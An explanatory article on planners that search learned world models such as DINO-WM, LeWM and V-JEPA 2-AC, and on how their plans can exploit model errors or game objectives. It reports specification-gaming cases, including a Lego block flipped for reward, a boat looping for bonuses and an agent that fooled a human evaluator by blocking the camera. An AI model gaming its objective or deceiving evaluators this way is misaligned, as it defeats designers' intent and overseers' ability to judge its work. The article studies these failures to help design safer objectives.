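# Unintended plans from search over learned world models

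## How a planner uses a learned world model

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that takes a description of the current state and a proposed action, and predicts what comes next. Engineers train it on recordings of an environment, such as videos of a robot arm paired with the commands that moved it. A planner is a search procedure that uses a world model to choose actions. It proposes many action sequences, predicts the result of each, scores the predictions with a formula that a designer wrote, and selects the best-scoring sequence to execute.

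Planners can also search a hand-written simulator, and they did so before learned models existed. Learned models matter when nobody can write the simulator or when the only input is a camera image. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) presented an early system that learned its model from images and searched it for plans while acting.

The search has access only to the model and the formula, so the winning plan can be unintended in two ways. It may rely on a prediction error and succeed only in the model, or it may succeed in reality but satisfy the formula in a way nobody wanted.

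### States, objectives and horizons

The state of an environment is whatever determines what an action will do next, such as where the objects are and how fast they are moving. An action is a single command, such as a small movement of a robot's gripper. A planner that works from a camera receives an image, not the state. A neural network called an encoder turns the image into a latent state, which is a list of numbers that the world model uses to represent the image.

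Two models with public code serve as examples. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a predictor on top of DINOv2, an existing image encoder that they left unchanged. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and a predictor together from raw pixels, and called the result LeWM. DINO-WM represents an image with 196 vectors, one for each patch, while LeWM uses a single vector.

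The core of the training is the same for both models. The predictor receives the latent state of a recorded frame and the action that followed, and outputs a latent state for the next frame. Training reduces the squared distance between that output and the encoding of the actual next frame. LeWM needs a second term in its training objective, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the prediction error to zero by encoding every image identically. Neither model learns from rewards or task labels. The planner receives the task only at planning time, as an image of the desired final state.

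The planner uses that picture in its objective, the formula that scores a predicted future. A designer can write an objective as a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise. DINO-WM and LeWM minimise a cost, which is the squared distance in latent space between the last predicted state and the encoding of the goal image. The horizon is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Both models predict one latent state per block of five actions, and a plan spans five blocks, so the horizon is five predictions, or 25 actions.

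### One planning cycle

Both releases search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples plans, keeps the best few, refits its sampling distribution to them and repeats. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran both models with the released planner. In one of their tasks, Wall, a dot starts in one of two rooms and has to pass through a door in the wall between them to reach the place shown in the goal image. A full cycle goes as follows.

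1. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state ẑ₀ and the goal image into a latent state g.
2. The planner draws 300 action sequences at random. In the first round they come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one, so they amount to aimless jitter.
3. For each sequence the predictor computes ẑ₁ from ẑ₀ and the first block of actions, then ẑ₂ from ẑ₁ and the second block, and so on to ẑ₅. From the second step on, its input is its own earlier output.
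4. The planner scores each sequence by its cost, C = ‖ẑ₅ − g‖². Only the last predicted state counts. The path to it is free.
5. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, computes their mean and variance, and makes these the new sampling distribution. It then goes back to step 2. After 30 rounds it returns the mean as the plan.
6. The agent executes the plan or the first part of it.
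7. The camera delivers a new image, and the cycle starts again from there.

In steps 2 to 5, the planner considers 9,000 candidate sequences and applies the predictor 45,000 times, all without acting in the environment. The final plan is an average of 30 good sequences and may not match any of them. This does little harm once the distribution has narrowed to one kind of plan, but averaging "go left" and "go right" around an obstacle would produce a bad plan. Maes and colleagues add that CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan overall and gets harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows.

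Search settings vary across tasks and protocols. Maes and colleagues report up to 30 rounds on PushT, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, but only 10 on their other tasks. The released DINO-WM protocol for Wall also stops each search after 10 rounds when it allows replanning. These settings matter partly because they affect computing time. With a smaller search of 100 sequences and 10 rounds, Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds per plan on one graphics processor. LeWM, with its much smaller latent state, plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

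Steps 6 and 7 together make up model predictive control (MPC), which means executing only the first part of a plan, observing the result and planning again. Systems differ in how much they execute before replanning. LeWM's evaluation executes all 25 actions before it replans, which is the least frequent correction the scheme allows. Zhou and colleagues compared running CEM once and executing the whole plan without feedback to running CEM inside an MPC loop. Replanning raised the success rate from 0.80 to 0.98 in a maze, from 0.74 to 0.96 on Wall and from 0.86 to 0.90 on PushT. It helps because each new search starts from a real image instead of a predicted one. But each search still uses the same objective and the same model, with the same errors.

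### Other searches, and policies trained inside the model

*RoboJEPA* (2026) describes CEM and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) as the standard searches for long action sequences. Both sample sequences around a current plan and score them with the model, but they refit the plan differently. CEM averages only the best few samples, weighting them equally, while MPPI averages all the samples, giving sequence i a weight proportional to exp(−Cᵢ/λ), where Cᵢ is the sequence's score and lower is better. The best sequence dominates the average when λ is small, and mediocre ones gain influence as λ grows.

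Gradient descent on the actions doesn't require many samples. The predictor is a neural network, so the planner can compute how a small change in each action would change the cost. It starts from a random sequence and repeatedly moves every action a little in the direction that lowers the cost: a ← a − η ∂C/∂a, where η is the step size. This takes little compute, but in its plain form it has worked badly. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a single gradient search succeeded on 22% of the maze problems and 28% of the PushT problems, far below CEM on both. To find the cause, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared the predicted and true costs of the same plan. The predicted cost is the objective computed on the future the model predicts, and the true cost is the same objective computed on what happens when the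 plan is executed. On 50 maze trajectories, gradient descent drove the predicted cost down while the true cost stayed high. CEM showed almost no gap there, though Tian and colleagues later found tasks on which a longer CEM search lowers success.

All of these methods search at decision time. The other main use of a world model is to train a policy, a function that maps each state directly to an action. The learning algorithm runs the policy through many imagined episodes inside the model and adjusts it to raise the predicted reward. After training, the policy acts without search or the world model. The Dreamer systems work this way. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human data. That agent still practised in the game itself for 100 million steps. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*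 (2025) introduced the agent's successor, Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded play.

A policy trained in imagination is open to the same errors as a plan, because both are selected using predicted reward. A plan based on a prediction error spoils one decision, and the next search starts from a new image, but a policy that has learned the error keeps it until someone retrains it. When training uses only recorded data, as with Dreamer 4, no real episode can expose the error until training ends. A planner is also easier to redirect. DINO-WM needs only a new goal image, whereas a policy trained for one reward needs further training for another.

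V-JEPA 2-AC is the best-known system that searches at decision time on physical robots. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), its predictor learned from about 62 hours of robot video and then controlled Franka arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. The planner uses CEM to bring predicted image features close to those of a goal image, executes one action and replans. In three reaching tasks it brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the goal. The researchers capped each sampled action at a movement of roughly 13 centimetres, because larger ones lay relatively far outside the training distribution (the states and actions on which the model was trained). Such planning is still slow. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), gives about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC, against about 4 minutes for a planner that generates video frames. *RoboJEPA* (October 2026) keeps the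 V-JEPA encoder and the planning loop but trains the predictor on a far larger mixture of robot demonstrations. The published results for DINO-WM and LeWM are in simulation, on mazes, block pushing, simple arms and, for DINO-WM, rope and loose particles.

### Two ways for the winning plan to be unintended

Model exploitation means choosing a plan because the world model wrongly predicts a good result for it. In one simulated case, the model predicted that a humanoid body would float in mid-air, and the planner based its plan on that prediction. Every learned model makes errors, but most affect plans that no planner would choose, and errors lead to exploitation only when they cause the planner to choose a plan. A plan can rank first either because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost, as Tian and colleagues point out, and the ranking does not distinguish the two. They call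 a plan "adversarial" if it reaches the goal in the model's prediction but misses it when executed. The term comes from images optimised to make a classifier mislabel them.

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in reality without producing the outcome the designer intended. It can happen even when every prediction is correct. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan, 2021) includes a planner that searches in the true simulator as a comparison. Such a planner has no model error to exploit, but it can still game a badly written objective.

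In a hypothetical case, a robot arm has to move the cups on a table into a crate, and the designer supplies a photograph of the empty table as the goal image. The crate is outside the camera's view.

| Plan | Does the model predict success? | Is the objective met in reality? | Does the intended outcome occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm lifts the cups into the crate one by one (ordinary success) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
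| The arm slides the tray, with all the cups on it, into the crate in one push (surprising and welcome) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gripper closes beside a cup, and the model wrongly predicts that the cup moves with it (model exploitation) | Yes | No | No |
| The arm sweeps the cups onto the floor, out of the picture (specification gaming) | Yes | Yes | No |

The tray plan gets the same three answers as the ordinary one. Much of the reason for using search is to find routes the designer had not thought of, and a filter that rejected every unfamiliar plan would reject the tray plan along with the one that leaves broken cups. Executing a plan and recomputing its cost on the real final image exposes the gripper's miss, because the predicted cost is low and the true cost is high. Somebody has to look at the floor to find the cups, because both costs are low in that case.

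*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts model exploitation in formal terms. Write J(π, T) for the reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less, if the environment behaves as transition model T describes. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π′, T′) > J(π, T′).

If T is reality and T′ is the learned model, then π is better in reality, but π′ is better according to the model. Only the ranking of policies affects the planner's choice, so a model that overrates every policy by the same amount does no damage. A model that is accurate on all policies but one can still lead to a bad choice if it ranks that policy first. The formal notion is also weaker than the everyday one in that it requires only that a reversed pair exists, and a particular search may never find that pair.

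Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking, a near-synonym of specification gaming, in the same form in 2022, but with two reward functions instead of two transition models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a faulty model reverses the order of two policies, some faulty reward function would reverse the same two in the true environment. The converse is false. For example, suppose the score depends only on which of two buttons the agent presses. The designer wants the first button, but the reward function gives the second a higher score. The planner presses the wrong button, and no prediction error could change the ranking, because nothing after the press affects the score.

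Planners that score plans in latent space produce a borderline case. In DINO-WM and LeWM, even the true cost depends on the encoder, because it is the distance between the encodings of the real final frame and the goal image. Suppose the goal image shows a bare table, and the encoder gives nearly the same encoding to a table with a small glass on it. A plan that leaves the glass standing then has a low predicted cost and a low true cost. The predictor made no mistake, and the encoder is as much a part of the objective as the goal image is. By the definitions above, this is therefore specification gaming, though an engineer might well classify it as a fault of the model.

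## Writing the objective

An objective reduces a predicted future to a single number, so the planner treats any two futures with the same number as equally good. If the formula omits some aspect of the future, the search can pick whichever version of it leads to the best score. In the cups example, the goal photograph omitted the floor. Designers mostly use one of four forms of objective: a hand-written reward, a goal image, a learned reward model or a logical goal. What gets left out depends on the form.

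### What each form leaves unscored

A hand-written reward is a formula over quantities the designer can measure, such as the height of a block or the points in a game. It tends to leave out conditions the designer took for granted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. To rule this out, the formula would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face, and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block.

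Designers often add bonuses for progress because a reward that arrives only at the end gives a learning algorithm little feedback. In the game Coast Runners, a boat earned a bonus for hitting green blocks along the race track. It went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A trained policy controlled the boat, but a planner with the same reward and an accurate model would also give this behaviour a high score. A bonus avoids this problem if it equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, because the boat then loses on one half of a loop whatever it gains on the other.

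With a goal image, the designer doesn't have to write a formula for the objective. But if the cost applies only to the final state, it doesn't constrain the path, and it never covers anything outside the image. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that such a cost doesn't keep the actions or the imagined states within the range of the training data, so the planner can exploit the model's errors as well as cause side effects such as broken cups. The image also specifies too much. As *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) notes, LeWM's latent state includes details irrelevant to the task, and the distance to the goal counts them too.

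A learned reward model is a network trained to predict people's judgements of outcomes. This helps because people can often recognise a good outcome they could not define. But the reward omits whatever the judges could not see. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluator. The network can also generalise badly to outcomes unlike those it learned from, which for a planner include imagined states that could never occur.

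A logical goal lists facts that must be true at the end of a plan. Planners that use such goals work with symbols instead of images. In STRIPS, a standard formalism for these planners, a state is the set of facts that are currently true, and a fact that can change is called a fluent. If the goal is "the robot is at B", every state with the robot at B satisfies it, whatever the values of the other fluents, so the robot can break a vase on the way and still achieve the goal.

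### Goal images and walls

A goal-image cost also assumes that, among the states it scores, those closer to the goal in latent space are actually nearer to reaching it. This assumption holds better over short distances than long ones. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that LeWM solves about 90% of problems when the goal is 25 steps away and fewer than 30% when it is 75 steps away.

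In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) looked for the cause in TwoRoom, a task much like Wall. There, a reproduction of LeWM reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Singh encoded images of many positions and compared the latent distance between each pair with the real distance. Latent distance at first rose with real distance, but it levelled off by about 80 units and fell slightly beyond 120. A dot far from its goal could therefore score better on the objective by moving farther away, and 26 of the 37 failed runs ended farther from the goal than they began.

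The latent state still contained the dot's position, which a linear readout recovered almost perfectly. Singh then used the distance between these recovered positions as the cost, without retraining the encoder or the predictor, and success on the far goals rose from 26% to 88%. A small network trained to predict how many steps separate two recorded frames did better as the cost, reaching 98%, although its output tracked real distance less closely. The wall explains the difference. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the network's cost was 24% higher if the wall lay between them, while the original latent distance was 4% lower.

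When the dot moves away and its cost falls, the predictor may be right, in which case the true cost falls along with the predicted one. By the definitions used so far, this is specification gaming, though an unproductive kind.

Two other groups got similar gains by changing only the cost. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained a network on the number of steps between recorded states, and raised LeWM's success on distant TwoRoom goals from 7.0% to 96.7%. When they shuffled the training labels, success was 0%, so the extra network alone doesn't explain the gain. They also found that the directions in latent space that carry the dot's position contribute less than 1% of the original cost. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) used a different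 encoder and learned the cost from the planner's own runs. They began with starting positions close to the goal, where the raw distance works, and treated later frames of a successful run as nearer the goal than earlier ones. They then repeated this from starting positions farther away. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a maze.

These learned costs also have omissions. Li and colleagues' cost led to no successes when the recordings covered the doorway poorly, and balanced coverage brought success back to 100%. The cost also showed limits when they rotated the wall and on the block-pushing task PushT. On the weights that Maes and colleagues released, Singh's step-counting network raised success from a baseline of 14% to 34%, even after Singh added imagined states to its training, while the plain position readout reached 70%. That model's predictor is less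 accurate, so its imagined states look unlike the real frames from which the network had learned. The large gains all come from simple navigation tasks that require finding a way round a wall. They are good evidence that the objective can be what limits a planner, but not that a step count would work as well for a robot in a kitchen.

### Stating a goal for a model someone else learned

With a goal image, the designer at least knows what is in the picture. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) argues that learned models make it harder to know what a logical goal leaves out.

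1. A logical goal fixes the facts it mentions and leaves the rest free.
2. In traditional planning problems, people wrote the model and the goal together. The model contained little beyond what the task needed, so the goal said exactly which parts of it should change.
3. A learned model may contain many facts and effects that the person stating the goal did not choose and does not know about.
4. That person will therefore omit more of what they want. The absence of a fact from the goal no longer means that nobody minds if it changes.
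5. The planner can then reach the goal by a plan that changes things the person wanted left alone.

Under one definition, a side effect is any change in the real world that executing the plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This includes harmless and welcome changes, so someone still has to decide which ones are bad. It also includes changes that the world model fails to predict.

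Several gaps in knowledge can lead to step 4. The person may not know that the model has a fluent for the vase, or may misunderstand a fluent, for example by misjudging how small an object must be for the model to label it "small". They may rely on the model's wrong prediction that a side effect is impossible. Or they may not think of the vase at all. Klassen and colleagues suggest that writing a model by hand sometimes brings the vase to mind, because the person has to think about the room. They also expect learned models to bring in more untrained users, who may assume that the system will fill in obvious details, as another person would.

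A robot with a hand-written model that has no vase in it will break the vase too, so step 2 is not a reason to prefer hand-written models. No goal could correct that omission, because it is in the model. If a learned model does represent vases, only the goal omits them, and an algorithm could detect the breakage before anyone executes the plan. Klassen and colleagues make this point and present learned models as an opportunity as well as a threat.

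Their position paper does not measure how often people omit things. *AM-Bench* (2026) provides a related measurement for language-model agents, which are not planners of the kind discussed here. It compared fully stated tasks with versions in which some information was missing or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, so the problem was easy to see. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0. A user whose agent finishes the task has little reason to suspect that something was missing from the instructions.

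*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives a small example of what such an omission does in symbolic planning. A robot truck must cross a grid to a factory. It leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, but its goal is only to reach the factory. A standard planner changed 17 facts outside the goal and blocked all three of the animals' goals. When the planner minimised the number of changed facts, it changed 13 but still blocked all three goals. When it minimised the number of blocked goals instead, it blocked only one.

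The number of changes is evidently a poor measure of harm. In another of their test problems, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open. The researchers wrote all these domains by hand and included facts about the oil, so the experiments show what a planner can do once its model represents the damage, but not whether a learned model would represent it.

### The price of a vase

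A made-up case shows how a penalty works and where it fails. A robot has to cross a room. The direct route takes 8 seconds and knocks over a vase, and a detour takes 12. If the cost is time alone, the robot breaks the vase. The designer now adds a penalty of w seconds for each predicted breakage, so the cost becomes

C = T + w·N,

where T is the travel time and N is the number of breakages the model predicts. The direct route costs 8 + w and the detour costs 12, so the detour wins only if w is greater than 4.

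| Objective | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 8 | 12 | Direct, vase broken |
| Time plus 3 per breakage | 11 | 12 | Direct, vase broken |
| Time plus 5 per breakage | 13 | 12 | Detour |
| Time plus 5 per breakage, no vase in the model | 8 | 12 | Direct, vase broken |
| Time plus 1,000 per breakage, no vase in the model | 8 | 12 | Direct, vase broken |

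The penalty w sets how many extra seconds the robot will take to avoid breaking a vase. A penalty of 5 protects the vase in this room, but if furniture lengthens the detour to 14 seconds, the robot goes back to breaking it. Uncertainty weakens the penalty further. If the model gives the direct route a one-in-four chance of hitting the vase and the planner uses the expected cost, w has to exceed 16 for the robot to take the detour in the original room.

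If the model cannot represent the vase, N is zero on both routes and no value of w helps. Executing the plan and recomputing its cost doesn't help either, because the recomputed cost uses the same representation and is again 8. If the model does represent the vase but wrongly predicts that the robot will squeeze past, the predicted cost is 8 and the true cost is 8 + w, so the mismatch is visible after one broken vase. The vase breaks in both cases, but the first failure is specification gaming and the second is model exploitation.

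In an intermediate case, the model represents an obstacle when given real observations but loses it during imagined steps. A collision penalty can work only while the imagined state still represents the obstacle. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* measured this loss with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the latent state whether an obstacle is present. The probe scored 0.85 on states based on real observations and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without obstacle coordinates from outside the model, the planner avoided no obstacles.

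### Scoring the path

A terminal cost applies only to the last predicted state. A running cost is a sum over all predicted states, C = c(ẑ₁) + c(ẑ₂) + … + c(ẑ_H), where H is the horizon. A terminal cost could in principle penalize breaking a vase, since the vase is still broken at the end, but it cannot penalize a robot for blocking a doorway for ten seconds and then moving on. Klassen and colleagues have the same gap in their side-effect measures and list side effects that occur before the plan's end as future work.

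Terminal costs have another weakness when the planner replans often. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, 2026) examines planners that optimise a plan of H steps but execute only the first K before planning again. The cost depends on the predicted state at step H, but the controller replans before it gets that far in the plan. Suppose that H is 5 and K is 1. One plan heads for the goal at once, while another waits for two steps and then hurries. Both arrive by step 5, so their terminal costs are equal. If the planner picks the waiting plan, the robot waits for one step, and then the planner searches again and may pick another waiting plan. In principle the robot could wait forever, even though the predicted cost is excellent at every step.

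Scoring the predicted state at step K instead of step H repaired the results on PushT and TwoRoom, and using running costs substantially repaired the results on a broader set of standard tasks. Vesessook and Yang conclude that a poor score under the usual setup can lead people to blame a usable model. The standard LeWM evaluation avoids this mismatch because it executes the whole plan before replanning.

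Running costs favour plans that make progress early, so a planner may reject a route that has to lead away from the goal first. Suppose a robot starts at distance 5 from its goal, with a wall in between. One plan drives up to the wall and stays there, at distances 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Another goes round through a door, at distances 6, 7, 5, 3 and 0. If the planner minimises a terminal cost equal to the final distance, it correctly chooses the door, because that plan scores 0 and the other scores 3. If it minimises a running cost equal to the sum of the distances, it chooses the plan that stops at the wall, which scores 16 against 21 for the door.

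*Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) studies planners that sum the latent distance over several steps and finds that they can get caught this way. The agent replans, picks similar actions and cycles near the obstacle. A larger search can help in shallow traps, but it does not remove them, because it only explores the same costs more finely. The paper adds a penalty that depends on where the agent has already been in the current episode. Vesessook and Yang likewise found that no single latent cost was enough on a version of TwoRoom with a distant door. The best one reached 26.5%, while a system that steered through intermediate waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

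### Constraints, penalties and people

A planner with a hard constraint discards any plan that violates it, however much time the plan would save. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates goals that a system has to reach from conditions that it has to maintain throughout. For example, a self-driving car has to reach its destination without colliding with anything on the way. Hard constraints suit conditions that must be maintained, provided that the designer can name them. If every plan in the search violates a constraint, the planner has nothing to execute and needs a fallback, such as stopping.

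Constraints on actions are more dependable than constraints on outcomes. A planner can check a rule such as "no movement over 13 centimetres" exactly, because the rule applies to the commands themselves. It has to check a rule such as "no broken vase" against predictions, which may be wrong. *Latent Energy Action Planning* enforces its limits on actions by projecting the finished plan onto the permitted range. This guarantees permitted actions, but because the projection comes after the search, the executed plan can differ from the best one the search found.

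Penalties on side effects are meant to cover effects that nobody thought to name in the objective. The crudest version penalises any difference from the starting state. Klassen and colleagues cite a warning from 2016 that an agent with such a penalty would also resist changes caused by nature or other people. This does no harm in the truck's grid, where nothing else moves while the truck acts, but it could in a busy kitchen, where other people are moving things too.

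Later penalties focus on lost options. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two. Relative reachability penalises actions that leave the agent unable to reach certain states. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards, on the theory that an action with large effects on many other objectives probably affects the one its designers really care about. Both need a weight, like w in the vase example. The paper contributes a method that adjusts this weight during operation to limit the rate of violations, instead of fixing it in advance.

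A penalty based only on the agent's own options can leave out everyone else's. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where it can reach the object but shorter agents cannot. For this reason, their truck planner counts the goals of the animals. This approach requires someone to list the other agents and their possible goals, and harm to anyone not on the list goes unpenalised. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, extends the idea to non-physical effects on what other agents know or believe. For instance, a robot that tidies away someone's keys leaves the owner with a false belief about where they are.

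These penalties also take computing time. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, every method for avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as standard planning. For the truck, minimising blocked goals increased the search time from half a second to 38 seconds. The time can also grow with the size of the model's vocabulary. In a storage problem, minimising changed facts took 7 seconds, but 164 seconds after the researchers added two irrelevant copies of every object. Standard planning stayed at 0.4 seconds. Their implementation was simple, and they expect that a better one could scale further. Still, Klassen and colleagues hope for learned models with large vocabularies, on which this method would be slowest.

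The remaining option is to ask people. A system can ask which features of a state it may change, but this works only if the model includes those features. It can also offer different plans and let the user choose. Klassen and colleagues point out that this can prevent even side effects that the model cannot represent, because a user who sees a route drawn across the living room may remember the vase. But a person has to attend to each plan, and a planner that searches again after every action can't ask each time.

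A reward model learned from human judgements spreads that effort over many plans, because people judge a batch of outcomes once and the model then scores every later plan. Judges who watched real runs would mark down the broken vase even if nobody had listed vases as a concern. However, the planner applies the learned reward to predicted states. If the vase is missing from those states, the reward model cannot penalise breaking it, however good the judgements were. Further feedback on executed plans can correct a faulty reward model, but it cannot add a missing object to the world model.

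### Leaving room for surprise

A designer could respond by constraining the planner until only familiar plans remain, but would then lose plans like the one with the tray of cups. Krakovna and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal. They place it on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. In Go, a strange winning move is no cause for concern because the formal objective of winning is also what the designers want, but few household tasks have an objective that captures so fully what their designers want.

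*Improvisation through Physical Understanding* (Xie, Ebert and colleagues, 2019) is an early demonstration with a learned world model. The model predicted camera images from a robot arm's actions. A user clicked on an object in the image and on the place where it should go, and the planner minimised the predicted distance between the object and that place, summed over the time steps. The objective had no term for tool use. When the robot had to move pieces of rubbish and had no ordinary tool, it picked up a water bottle and swept them aside with it. It also wiped a plate with a sponge, although it had never encountered a sponge.

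People had guided the robot's arm through 1,200 demonstrations of tool use with twenty tools, and the first round of the search drew its samples from a model of those demonstrations. The robot had therefore seen sweeping before, though not with the bottle. On ten tasks with unfamiliar tools, the objects ended up 5.6 centimetres from their targets on average, compared with 13.0 centimetres for the same planner without demonstrations to guide its search and 14.1 for direct imitation. In three of the ten tasks, the objects ended up 10 centimetres or more from their targets. In another test, the robot used a tool to push two objects at once but pushed a single object directly with its arm, so it was not just reproducing the demonstrations. For that test, half of the first samples came from the demonstration model and half were random.

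Moving the bottle is a side effect under Klassen and colleagues' definition, because the user asked only for the rubbish to move. A strong enough penalty on every changed fact would have ruled the plan out, but a penalty on lost options would probably have allowed it, since anyone can still use the bottle afterwards. The same distinction applies to the tray of cups and the cups on the floor. Both plans are unfamiliar and move things in bulk, but only one leaves people without cups. If a designer wants to keep the useful surprises, it makes sense to penalise what a plan takes away from people and leave the method open.

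That freedom depends on accurate predictions. When Xie and colleagues trained their model on randomly collected data, it very often predicted that the robot would grasp a tool on approaching it, even with the gripper in the wrong place. In one such run, the best-scoring plan relied on a grasp that failed when the robot tried it. The researchers kept the objective, which was the same one that had produced the plan with the water bottle, and added examples of the robot reaching for tools to the training data.

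## Training the model for use by a planner

The extra examples of reaching for tools presumably helped because the planner was searching among grasps, and the random recordings contained few grasps. The model's average prediction error might not have revealed that gap. Engineers compute this error on recordings set aside from training, in which a person, a random process or an older policy chose the actions. A planner chooses its own actions, so an error that is rare in the recordings can still determine what the robot does.

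Suppose a search considers 9,000 plans, only one of which reaches the goal. The model correctly predicts that this plan will succeed, but it also predicts success for nine plans that will fail. Its predictions are correct for 99.9% of the plans, yet nine of the ten plans it ranks highest will fail.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. Their models output a probability for each possible next state s′, given a state s and an action a. Two separate optimisations follow each other:

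- Training chooses the model's parameters θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a) over the recorded transitions.
- Planning chooses actions to maximise the expected Σ r(s, a) over the predicted steps.

The reward r appears only in the planner's objective, not in the model's training objective. Training therefore weights errors on a transition that no good plan would include as heavily as errors on one that determines whether a plan works.

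To test whether more accurate models lead to better plans, researchers trained 1,000 models on cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 on half cheetah, a simulated running robot. They then correlated each model's likelihood score, a measure of its predictive accuracy, with the reward a planner earned by using it. A correlation close to 1 would mean that accuracy translated directly into good plans. For cart-pole, the correlation was 0.59 on recordings of expert runs, 0.34 on recordings made during learning and −0.06 on data spread over the whole state space. For half cheetah, the figures were 0.07, 0.46 and 0.19, in the same order.

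They also tried to make a model worse for planning without making it less accurate. They took a cart-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood, the usual accuracy score. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Ordinary training doesn't look for such a model, so the result doesn't show how often one arises by accident. It does show that likelihood can fail to distinguish a useful model from a much less useful one.

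One possible remedy is to give more weight in training to transitions near a good trajectory. This helped on cart-pole when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Training only on points very close to that trajectory made performance worse, because the controller strayed into states for which the model had little training data.

### Five tasks compared with the true simulator

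Lutter and colleagues ran the same planner with either a learned model or the simulator and compared the rewards. The five tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, walking, and getting a humanoid to stand. For each task, they recorded 500 episodes from five stages of another agent's training, which ranged from random movement to skilled behaviour. They tuned the planner's settings on the simulator and kept them fixed for the learned models.

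The models were small networks that received the simulator's measurements instead of images, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. On four of the tasks, planning with the best learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator. On the humanoid, every learned model failed. The plan in which the body floats in mid-air came from this task, and the planner overestimated its reward at nearly every time step. With the true simulator, it rarely did so on any task.

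Their most informative experiment varied the training horizon, the number of steps over which a model predicts from its own earlier outputs during training. Training over three to five steps generally worked best, even though the plans typically covered 50 or more steps. With much longer training horizons, the prediction error on unseen recordings kept falling, but the reward dropped on the finger and ball-in-cup tasks. Choosing the model by its prediction error would have meant choosing one of the worse ones for these tasks.

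In the ball-in-cup example, the model correctly predicted collisions between the ball and cup when the researchers ran recorded actions through it. But during planning, the search found an action sequence for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup. The recordings tested collisions under a limited set of actions, while the planner tried many others and was rewarded for finding one where the model failed to predict the collision.

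In the same task, only a model with a coarse time step earned a high reward, even though its prediction error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. Lutter and colleagues suggest that the ball's path after a bounce need not be precise, as long as the ball cannot pass through the cup. Average prediction error does not distinguish an imprecise bounce from a ball that passes through the cup.

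Averaging the predicted reward over several separately trained models also helped. With models that predict a single next state, it doubled the reward on this task and raised it by up to 20% on the others. Models that predict a range of possible next states generally gained more. But averaging did not prevent exploitation. Lutter and colleagues concluded that future work should include the planner in the model's training to reduce the difference between expected and obtained reward.

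### How errors compound

A planner applies the model repeatedly, so a wrong prediction becomes the input to the next one. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95 and never recovers from a mistake. The chance that it is still right after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Suppose a second model makes mistakes just as often, but each step taken from a wrong state has a 50% chance of returning it to the correct one. Its chance of being right after 20 steps is about 91%. A test that scores only single-step predictions from real states gives both models the same score.

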